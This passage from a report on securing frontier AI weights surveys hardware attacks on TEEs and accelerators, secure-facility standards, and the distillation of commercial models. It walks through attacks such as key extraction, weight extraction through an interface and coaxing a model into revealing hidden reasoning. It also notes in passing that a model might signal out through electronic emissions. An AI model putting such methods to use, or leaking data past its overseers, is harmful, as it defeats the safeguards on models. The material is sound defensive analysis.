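The overhead is higher for training because the accelerators constantly exchange adjustments to the weights, and confidential mode encrypts all of that traffic. If the total cost rises in proportion to training time, a 13% slowdown would add about $10 million to GPT-4's reported training cost. Older results were far worse. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training on four protected accelerators took 8.7 times as long on average and almost 42 times as long at worst. The software split each exchange into smaller ones that all needed encrypting, and their number grew with the number of accelerators. Tuning reduced the slowdown to about three times.

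None of these tests covers a large cluster. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, so even serving our model would take two servers at 16 bits, though it would fit on one at 8 bits. Accelerators in different servers normally send data straight to the network, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this. The data has to pass through the processors at both ends instead, over an encrypted connection that carries about 10 gigabytes a second. A training run on tens of thousands of accelerators depends on these transfers, so it could lose much more than 13%. A new standard called TDISP should eventually let accelerators and network cards share one protected environment, but Asad and Grunseid say the hardware and drivers for it are not yet shipping on their platform.

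Confidential mode also disables the detailed timing and profiling tools engineers use to diagnose slow jobs, because the measurements could leak protected data. Hardware protection looks practical today for serving models but is unproven for training at the frontier.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

A server's main memory sits on modules that plug into the motherboard, so everything the processor stores there travels over exposed wiring. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

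| Attack | Memory type | Cost of device | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to the motherboard |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Access to the motherboard, a logic analyser |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | Under $1,000 | Access to the motherboard, control of the operating system's kernel |

Battering RAM manipulates the signals to reach protected memory. KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work, says it defeats both Intel's and AMD's protections, leaves no trace and exploits a hardware weakness that is hard to fix. WireTap only observes the signals. According to Keysight (2025), its inventors recorded the encrypted traffic of an Intel server with a logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals. Because the processor always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way, an attacker can build a dictionary that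 translates encrypted values back into the originals.

TEE.fail extends this method to current servers. Earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, which on RAND's scale only an OC3 syndicate or a state could afford. The equipment now fits the $1,000 budget of an amateur, who would still have to get into the data centre. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack and notes that the attacker must also have compromised the kernel. The kernel requirement would hinder a visiting technician but not a dishonest operator, who already controls the kernel and is the person confidential computing should keep out.

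The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail extracted attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines, and used them to defeat NVIDIA's confidential mode as well. This is worse than reading one machine's memory, because someone who has an attestation key can sign a false report for an unprotected computer, and the key server will send that computer the key to the weights. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can buy a server of the same type and extract its attestation key without touching the developer's machines. A developer should therefore accept reports only from individual processors it has registered, which forces the attacker to reach one of those.

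Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view, according to SecurityWeek. This is reasonable if the owner of the weights also controls the building, but less reassuring for a developer that rents servers and relies on the hardware so that it doesn't have to trust the cloud provider. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers think rogue cloud staff, technicians or law enforcement could carry out their attack, or that somebody could tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping, in which case the developer itself would install the interposer.

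Accelerators such as the B200 are harder to tap this way because their memory is in the same package as the chip. But they still rely on the processor's TEE, so the attack on the processor was enough.

### Flipping bits in an accelerator

GPUHammer, which University of Toronto researchers presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, needs no physical access. It adapts an older attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. One bit can matter a great deal. In a 16-bit number of the type the researchers attacked, flipping the highest bit of the exponent can multiply a weight by 2¹⁶:

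0.01 × 65,536 ≈ 655

On an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, a single bit flip in memory reduced an image model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker had to run code on the same card as the victim, with the memory's error correction switched off. In response, NVIDIA advised customers to switch error correction on, which slowed the researchers' card by up to about 10%. NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell data-centre accelerators have error correction on by default.

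GPUHammer is therefore a minor threat to a developer that doesn't share its accelerators. But it shows why signing a model file is not enough, since the attack changes the weights after the server has checked the signature. Guo and Tomlinson mention another risk of sharing. If an accelerator doesn't clear its memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data.

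### Firmware and management controllers

Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware attacks among the most significant threats to AI data centres, because firmware has more power than the operating system and survives when engineers wipe a machine. An intruder who alters UEFI, the firmware that starts the main operating system, can keep control of the server even after engineers replace its disks.

Most servers contain a small second computer, the baseboard management controller. Administrators use it to restart a machine, change its boot settings or update its firmware remotely, even when the main operating system has crashed. Researchers have found controllers that leaked credentials, gave outsiders full remote access or let them move from the controller to the main machine. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators with eight to a server has 1,250 of these controllers, probably all of the same kind, so one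 flaw could expose every server.

Secure boot and attestation help protect against altered UEFI firmware, which fails its signature check or produces the wrong measurement, so the key server does not release the key. The management controller is harder to cover because it runs its own firmware, which an attestation report on the main processor's software may not include. A TEE should still prevent an intruder who hijacks the controller from reading the weights, but the intruder could shut down servers during a training run. On a cluster without TEEs, which may be the only practical kind for large training runs, the intruder could also take over the servers and read everything on them.

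A customer who rents a whole server and has full access to it may be able to leave altered firmware behind for the next customer, so a developer should check or reinstall the firmware on a rented machine before loading weights onto it.

### What the SL5 standard asks of accelerators

The SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, calls for accelerators that protect the weights even when an attacker has compromised the rest of the server.

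| Requirement | Purpose | NVIDIA Blackwell today |
|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | A hijacked server can't read the weights | Depends on the processor's TEE |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Nobody can read data by tapping a cable | Available between accelerators in one server |
| Tamper protection for computing cores and memory | Physical attacks fail or destroy the data | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks |
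| Signed code only | An intruder can't run their own program on the chip | Depends on the processor's TEE |

If the accelerator were isolated from the server in this way, the weights would arrive encrypted and the server would never hold them in readable form. The accelerator would block the server's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring access. It would also keep its own identity key, set during manufacture, in storage the server can't reach. TEE.fail is a strong argument for this design, because an attacker who broke the processor's TEE would no longer defeat the accelerator's protection as well.

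Tamper protection is the hardest requirement to specify. The weights must be unencrypted inside the chip during computation, so the protection must cover the computing cores and memory as well as the small component that stores the keys. For example, a chip might erase its data when it detects an intrusion. The standard lets each developer choose the mechanism based on its own assessment of the risks.

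### Leaking weights through permitted operations

Requiring signed code doesn't fully protect the weights. A server controls an accelerator by sending it a long sequence of small operations, such as multiplying two matrices or copying a result. An intruder on the server can't add new operations but may be able to choose the order and inputs of signed ones, so that individually harmless operations do harm in combination. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

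Suppose the accelerator holds a secret block of weights W. To answer a user, it multiplies W by numbers that represent the user's text, runs the result through many more steps and sends out a word. An intruder could instead ask it to multiply W by the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and then to copy out the result:

W × I = W

The model needs both operations for everyday use, but an attacker can combine them to extract a block of weights. Repeating this for each block would yield the whole model. An egress limit would still slow the theft, since the attacker has to move the stolen blocks out of the facility.

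One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to accept only approved sequences of operations. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does this and keeps the processor out of the trusted part of the system, but it requires the chip maker's cooperation. The other remedy is to merge many small operations into a few large ones, called fused kernels, and verify that no kernel or combination of kernels can leak the weights. A developer can do this without the chip maker, but it makes the software more complicated.

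Both remedies suit a server that runs one finished model, because the server repeats nearly the same sequence of operations for every token. Developers already bundle those operations for speed, as in the 181-task test, but bundling protects nothing if an intruder can submit a different bundle. The remedies suit interpretability research much less well, because researchers make unplanned requests for internal values. The standard lists as an open question whether these checks are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability.

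### Why this is a purchasing decision

A developer can't add memory isolation or tamper protection to a chip it already owns. The designers have to include these features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say the features take years to develop and that buyers can't influence a chip maker's plans retroactively. Their target for making SL5 possible is 2028 or 2029. If a new feature takes three years from a customer's request to a delivered chip, a feature requested in December 2026 would arrive in December 2029, at the end of that window.

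The standard therefore tells developers to write the features into their purchase contracts and to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Testing a sample is a good way to find a feature that fails on every chip, but a poor way to find a few chips that somebody has altered. If one accelerator in a thousand has a hidden modification, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and the tests might still miss it.

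In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo doubts that AI companies will pay for enough security on their own, partly because they fear falling behind rivals. He wants the US government to fund research on accelerator security and to license anti-tamper technology, some of which it has considered too sensitive to share. He also proposes public test centres where specialists would try to break into AI hardware. These would be especially useful to smaller buyers, who otherwise have to rely on the chip maker's claims. The research would aim for at least Technology Readiness Level 5, which roughly means that a component works in a realistic setting. Chip makers would still have to design that component into a product.

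A developer that designs its own accelerators, as Google does, can make this decision itself. Other developers have to persuade a supplier whose customers mostly want speed.

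## Isolated networks and secure buildings

An attacker must reach the motherboard to tap a memory bus, so developers can help protect weights by controlling who enters the building. They can also restrict what the machines inside can connect to. Other industries have long done both under the name "industrial security".

### Factories and defence contractors

In engineering, industrial security means protecting the control systems that run factories, power stations and water plants. Under IEC 62443, the main international standard, engineers divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. They also define each permitted link between zones, which is called a conduit. A chemical plant might put its reactor controllers in one zone and its office computers in another, and let only production figures pass between them. Each zone has a target security level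 from SL1 to SL4, but these are unrelated to RAND's levels.

In defence, industrial security means protecting classified work at private companies. Under the US National Industrial Security Program, a company needs a facility clearance before it can access classified information. The government checks the company for foreign ownership or influence, clears its key managers and inspects its sites. The most sensitive intelligence work must take place in rooms that meet ICD 705, a 2010 directive on their construction and security.

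AI developers can copy the zones and the walls without asking anyone. They can't copy the government's legal powers.

### Segmentation and air gaps

Zones and conduits are a form of segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts and filtering the traffic between them. An intruder in one part still has a path to the others, so the filter has to stop them. An air gap removes that path by leaving the network with no connection to any outside network. Data then enters or leaves only when somebody carries it.

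Attackers can still cross an air gap. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, spread on USB drives and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet. Nevo also lists emanations, the stray signals that electronic equipment gives off, among the routes an attacker could use. An air gap should hinder theft more than sabotage, because Stuxnet only had to get a small program in, while a weight thief also has to get terabytes out.

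### NIST's four zones

The US government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In July 2026, NIST published a first step towards them, Guo and Tomlinson's draft SP 800-239. NIST had already written security guidance for scientific supercomputers, so the draft focuses mainly on what is different about AI.

| Zone | Scientific supercomputer | AI data centre |
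|---|---|---|
| Computing | Simulations on linked machines | Far more accelerators, of many designs, with a large and fast-changing set of software |
| Storage | Fast file systems for very large datasets | Also vast stores of raw text, images and video, with frequent imports from outside |
| Access | Logins and data transfers for researchers and administrators | Also a gateway for requests to the model |
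| Management | Configuration, scheduling and monitoring | The same, with much heavier monitoring of users, data and models |

The access zone has probably changed most, because a supercomputer serves a limited group of researchers, while a popular model may take requests from millions of strangers. Customers may also share hardware. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want privacy, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to protect the site from both users and model owners.

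Their recommendations include logging every request and answer, and requiring a person to approve a model before it goes into service. They also want tests and compliance checks built in from the start, which they call "verification-by-design". Most of this is sensible but general. For example, they write that high-security sites can limit the rate of traffic in and out, but they don't suggest a rate.

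The four zones also group equipment by function rather than by value. The storage zone holds both scraped web pages and finished checkpoints. Under IEC 62443, these would go in different zones because their security needs are so different. Guo and Tomlinson don't sort raw data, intermediate data and weights by their security requirements, though they say doing so is very important.

Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, according to the Guo and Tomlinson publication page. The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) warns that it may enter government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. The draft does not cover buildings, power, cooling, suppliers or staff, which NIST plans to cover in a related project.

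### Where existing standards fall short

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines how well widely used security standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, suit a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It finds many of the controls useful there, but the standards were written for a different kind of network.

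Ordinary data centres put much of their security at the perimeter, where firewalls inspect traffic entering and leaving. In a training cluster, most traffic is internal. If 10,000 accelerators each fully used a 400-gigabit connection, they would send 500 terabytes, or 250 copies of our 2-terabyte model, every second. No ordinary firewall could inspect that much traffic, and one more copy of the weights moving between machines would be hard to notice.

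The same report finds that existing standards do too little to protect checkpoints, and that an intruder in the management network could spread across a whole cluster. It recommends treating checkpoint storage and the management network as among the site's most sensitive systems. Pausing training to investigate an alarm is also expensive. If GPT-4's reported $78 million training cost covered a 90-day run, each day's pause would waste nearly $900,000. The report therefore recommends that developers write plans in advance for events such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning.

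Like NIST, the Foundation for American Innovation favours overlays on existing catalogues over an entirely new standard. This seems right for rules about storage and access, but an overlay can't make internal traffic inspectable. Someone has to build equipment that can do that, or developers have to limit the damage at the cluster's edge.

### Power and cooling

An attacker who stops the cooling pumps can halt a training run without accessing a server. Pumps, chillers, generators and fire suppression have their own control systems, which a building contractor may maintain over a remote connection.

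IEC 62443 applies here almost unchanged. The cooling controllers go in their own zone. They may need temperature readings from the cluster, but the cluster doesn't need to accept commands from them. A one-way link can carry the readings out without giving an intruder in the cooling system a path to the servers. Contractors have to visit in person, with an escort, instead of logging in remotely.

A one-way link protects the weights but not the cooling pumps, so the cooling system also needs simple safety devices that work without the network, such as a switch that starts a spare pump when the temperature rises. Separate secure rooms on one site may share pipes and power, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to isolate these shared systems.

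### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues' standard covers the network, building, hardware, staff and suppliers in one design. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is an overlay on SP 800-53, so companies that already use that catalogue can see what they would have to add.

The design has two network layers. Researchers work in the outer layer, the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any external network. The inner layer consists of the weight enclaves, which have strict rules on code and outgoing data.

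The SL5 Network may include several data centres and remote offices. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link between sites, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. This stretches the meaning of "air gap", because the encrypted traffic still travels through cables that outsiders may be able to reach. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether such links can withstand attacks by a determined state. Weight enclaves have stricter rules: each must fit in one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave.

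Everything with a network path to protected material belongs in a "Red Zone", a room or building that follows the relevant parts of ICD 705. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. The zone has no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following them in. If protected material is left out in the room, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

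Servers in the weight enclaves also go inside shielded racks, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels:

10^(100/10) = 10¹⁰

The shielding lets through only a ten-billionth of a signal's power. It should stop spies from reading stray signals, and stop a model from sending messages by varying its machine's emissions. Such signals are a bigger danger to encryption keys than to terabytes of weights, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for advice on whether a weaker specification would be enough.

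The supplier rules follow existing NIST guidance. Developers list their suppliers by how critical they are, assess them continuously, and require them to impose the same security terms on subcontractors. Developers also buy from more than one source where they can, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Buying from several sources is hardest for advanced accelerators, because very few companies make them.

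Certification may be the weakest part of the design. The government accredits rooms for classified intelligence, but under the SL5 standard a company's own security chief or site security manager approves its secure rooms. These employees will find it hard to declare a building unfit after their employer has spent billions on it. Thiergart and colleagues list this as another open question.

Version 0.1 starts with buildings, hardware and organisation because these take years to put in place and the target is 2028 or 2029. A company can change its login rules in a week, but it can't quickly add a shielded shell to a working data centre. Version 0.1 therefore leaves out most ordinary controls, which later versions will add from Impact Level 6, the US defence department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. A developer that met every rule in version 0.1 would still be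 well short of SL5.

### Training across several sites

Keeping each enclave in one facility is hardest for very large training runs, because one site may not get enough electricity. Developers therefore want to combine several sites. Guo and Tomlinson report that Microsoft is linking data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a study of an even larger scheme, with 23 data centres, 4,800 kilometres of cable and 10 gigawatts of power.

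In standard training, each site works on different data and all of them combine their adjustments after every step. With a trillion weights and 16-bit adjustments, each site sends 2 terabytes per exchange. If a step takes 10 seconds, the schedules compare as follows:

| Exchange | Sent per site each day | Average connection speed |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 17,280 TB | 1.6 terabits a second |
| Every 10 minutes | 288 TB | 27 gigabits a second |
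| Once a day | 2 TB | 185 megabits a second, or a portable drive |

Even the daily exchange is 100 times what a 20-gigabyte egress limit would allow. Raising the limit would defeat its purpose, because an update is as large as the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar point about slow links between groups of chips. A link that takes 10 hours to send one update may discourage training across it, but is far too fast to prevent theft.

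The remaining option is to move data between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a daily exchange as one speculative possibility, and accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

#### Methods that exchange updates less often

A family of methods called DiLoCo lets sites train separately for many steps before they combine their results. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the basic procedure. All sites start with the same weights. After a set number of steps, each site subtracts its new weights from the starting ones, and the system averages the differences. Suppose there are two sites, and a weight that starts at 0.50 ends at 0.44 at one and 0.48 at the other. The differences are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. Simple averaging would set the weight to 0.46. DiLoCo instead treats the 0.04 as a direction to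 move in and also takes earlier updates into account, which gives better models. Every site then continues from the new value.

The Google team found that its newest version, in which sites don't have to wait for each other, performed about as well as standard training. But that version was designed for exchanges far more frequent than once a day. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes another system, which schedules exchanges at fixed intervals, such as every 10 minutes.

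Rahman estimates how much useful computing power remains when sites exchange updates every H steps. For a model with 250 billion weights, the formula is roughly:

1 − 0.05 × log₁₀(H)

At 50 steps, about 91% of the computing power remains. A site that takes 10-second steps would complete 8,640 in a day, and the formula puts the remainder at about 80%. Losing a fifth of the computing power would be a large loss, but perhaps an acceptable one for a model that a state badly wants to steal. However, Rahman's scenarios use intervals of no more than about 50 steps, so a full day is a very long extrapolation. The formula also leaves out the loss from averaging many sites that have drifted apart, which is the larger problem in most of Rahman's scenarios. A few large sites should therefore do much better than hundreds of small ones.

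Experiments also show some loss of quality when exchanges are infrequent. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), a model that exchanged updates at every step reached a prediction error of 2.72 on held-out text, against 2.80 for DiLoCo with 100 exchanges in total. Better timing reduced the error to 2.78 with only 73 exchanges. A 100-day run with daily deliveries would also have about 100 exchanges, but that doesn't show that a trillion-weight model could tolerate thousands of steps between them.

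#### The courier's journey

Carrying drives between sites by road or air adds a delay that a network would not. If a delivery takes four hours, sites that stop and wait lose a sixth of every day. If they keep training, they will take another 1,440 steps before the drives arrive, and the updates will be out of date. DiLoCo can tolerate short delays, but the Google team usually sets the delay to two steps.

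Each drive could hold only the day's changes to the weights, which are of little use without the starting weights. A stolen drive would then do less harm than a stolen checkpoint, even if the thief had the key. However, a thief who already had an old checkpoint could use a series of drives to keep it up to date. Incoming drives can also carry malware or a sabotaged update, so each site should verify the signature and check that the changes are not suspiciously large.

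Compression might make the drives unnecessary. Rahman assumes, based on results from a 72-billion-weight model, that developers can shrink updates 150-fold and lose only about 1% of the useful computing power. At that rate, 2 terabytes becomes about 13 gigabytes, which fits within a daily limit of 20 gigabytes. But the ban on network links between enclaves would have to change, and a whole day's changes may not compress as well as those from a few training steps.

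Reinforcement learning looks better suited to daily deliveries than pretraining. Much of the work is generating attempts at a task, which secondary sites could do with slightly old weights. They would send back text and scores, which are small, and receive new weights by courier each day. For pretraining, the safest choice is still one very large site. If no site can get enough power, the developer has to choose between a slower run and a fast encrypted link that the standard doesn't allow.

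### Would any company accept this?

A developer that moved its best model onto an SL5 network today could no longer offer it to the public online. Its engineers would have to work in windowless rooms without ordinary internet access, while rivals carried on as before. Many executives would refuse because of the isolation alone, and the supplier rules are another reason to refuse.

Defence contractors accept similar conditions partly because they can't get classified contracts otherwise. For most of their work, AI developers have no customer that requires such conditions. Thiergart acknowledged in 2025 that government methods fit the industry badly. Many of its technical staff are not US citizens, strict separation of information between teams would slow research too much, and few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert.

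The task force replies that companies don't have to accept isolation yet. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the aim is to let US developers activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Until then, developers would make the preparations that take years but postpone any measures that hurt productivity.

A company can make some preparations at low cost. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short online post, suggests installing extra network cables before they are needed. A company could also find out, with employees' consent, which websites they need and look for replacements, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It could try out a secure way to access weights while staff can still go back to the old one, to see where the new one gets in their way.

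The buildings are far more expensive. In a proposal on the website of the think tank IFP, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and asks the US government to help build and own them. The plan starts with small pilot sites that run finished models but do no pretraining, which avoids the problem of training across sites. In an emergency, these sites could also house models that turn out to be dangerous after training.

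There are small signs that the idea isn't hopeless. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 standard, although this doesn't imply endorsement, according to its acknowledgments. Some customers already want isolated AI. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets US agencies train and run models on isolated systems. But the product uses open models, and government agencies are used to isolated networks, so it is weak evidence about whether a commercial developer would give up its public service.

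Keeping the option open is a good reason to build early, but the developer has to use it in time. If activation takes six months, the developer must decide at least six months before it needs the protection, probably before it knows how capable the model will be. An emergency shelter shortens the wait but protects only the copies moved into it, so a spy who copied a checkpoint before the move would still have the model.

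## Copying a model without taking its weights

Even if a developer secures every checkpoint, others can copy much of what the model can do without accessing the files. A rival with a customer account can train its own model on the answers it receives, a method called distillation. An outsider may be able to calculate some of the weights from the numbers the interface returns. An engineer who changes jobs also takes knowledge of how the model was built to the new employer.

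### How distillation works

The rival starts with a weaker model of its own, the student. It collects a large set of prompts, sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It throws out wrong answers and refusals, then fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the teacher generated the examples.

Distillation is a legitimate and common technique that developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. They can train the student model on the probability the teacher model assigned to every possible next token. The student learns more from these probabilities than from the chosen token alone, which is usually all a customer sees.

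The teacher can also score the student's own attempts, and those scores guide reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, using Claude this way.

### The September 2026 warning

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development. They allege, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of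 data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The lists are unusually specific, but the dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the mismatch.

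China rejected the accusations the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Writing in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) object in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies provided no evidence. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry did not address the allegations against particular companies. Stan also found no sign that any of the companies had publicly addressed them by 10 September.

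The developers have published more detail than the agencies. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security. Anthropic published minimum counts of the exchanges (each one request and its answer) it attributes to each company, in February and again in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

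| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Before the February report |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |

In February, Anthropic's count for DeepSeek had been only 150,000.

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with the accused companies and supports export controls against China. But OpenAI and the agencies accuse some of the same companies, and Anthropic says industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. Internazionale's *Anthropic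 disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

### Why distillers are hard to spot

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A busy coding agent could make 850 requests in a day. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the day's answers would total 12 gigabytes, which is under the 20-gigabyte daily egress limit used as an example earlier.

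Moonshot's traffic must have been even harder to recognise, because some of it came from real customers. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded requests meant for its own Kimi model to Claude, showed users Claude's answers and saved at least some of them for training. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day.

The companies get their accounts from resellers called "transfer stations", which use false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

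NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for patterns across accounts, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to share what they find. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. This amounts to defensive data poisoning, and honest customers may also get worse answers. If a developer handles 100 million requests a day and wrongly suspects one in a thousand, it will give worse answers to 100,000 innocent requests daily. The agencies also say that distillers already test for such countermeasures.

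### Getting at the hidden reasoning

Distillers especially want the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because a student model can learn more from it than from the answer. Anthropic normally sends customers only a summary of the reasoning, plus a code that its servers use to look up the full text when the conversation continues. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these codes and got Claude to turn them back into the original text in new sessions. Alibaba used the simpler method of adding an instruction to every request, which made Claude write its reasoning in the visible answer. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

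Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that Xint, a security company, found a related flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long session so that the model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning records from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. The finding does not show that a rival used this method.

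Ordinary access control works well for this problem. A stored reasoning record should work only for the account, session and model that produced it, and a server can check this before using the record. It is much harder to stop a model from repeating its reasoning when someone finds a clever way to ask.

### How much ability the student gains

DeepSeek itself published useful measurements in January 2025, when it distilled R1 into smaller public models with about 800,000 examples.

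| Model | Competition maths | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion weights) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled student (32 billion weights) | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Same size, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Distilled student (1.5 billion weights) | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger student came within about 7 percentage points of its teacher in maths and 9 in science. It did far better in maths than a model of the same size that learned by its own trial and error. The smallest student did much worse, so a rival needs to start with a capable model.

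These results are nearly two years old, and DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning and no bans to evade, but Alibaba's alleged harvest was almost 190 times as large. Neither test involves long tasks, such as a day of programming, where small errors add up and a student model might fall further behind.

More recent claims include fewer numbers. Anthropic says, without giving figures, that its research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and work by agents from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, and that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the exchanges contain little about those subjects. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios said in April that foreign actors could release models that appear to match American ones at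 a fraction of the cost. A model can match another on popular tests and still be worse at work the tests don't cover.

Distillation also costs money. If Alibaba's 151 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or $7.5 million at $25 per million tokens. Shared subscriptions and stolen keys would lower the bill, but the rival would still have to pay to train the student model. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. RAND cites analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Distillation may have saved DeepSeek a lot of research, but the company still needed chips and engineers.

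### Extracting weights through the interface

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour, whereas extraction recovers some of its actual weights. A language model's final layer is a matrix W. It multiplies a list of internal numbers h to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W × h

Suppose h contains 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Each answer then comes with 50,000 scores, but the scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. An attacker who collects a few thousand complete lists of scores can count those ways and so learn the model's width. The same lists determine W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

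In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini used this method to recover the final layers of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The team estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers boost any token's score. By boosting a few tokens at a time, the team could work out every token's score. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the team told them about the attack. OpenAI restricted the use of boosting together with reported probabilities, which made the attack much more expensive.

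The attack recovered only a model's final layer, a small part of the whole. If our trillion-weight model had a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 16,000 internal numbers (its width), its final layer would contain 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3% of the total. Earlier layers are much harder to recover because their outputs pass through many more steps before reaching the customer. RAND still lists model extraction as a way to steal know-how, reasonably, since even a model's width is a design secret.

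### Ideas that fit in a conversation

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from July 2026, covers the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, from new architectures to tricks for cleaning data. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival that stole two years' worth of methods would need an eighth as much computing power for the same performance.

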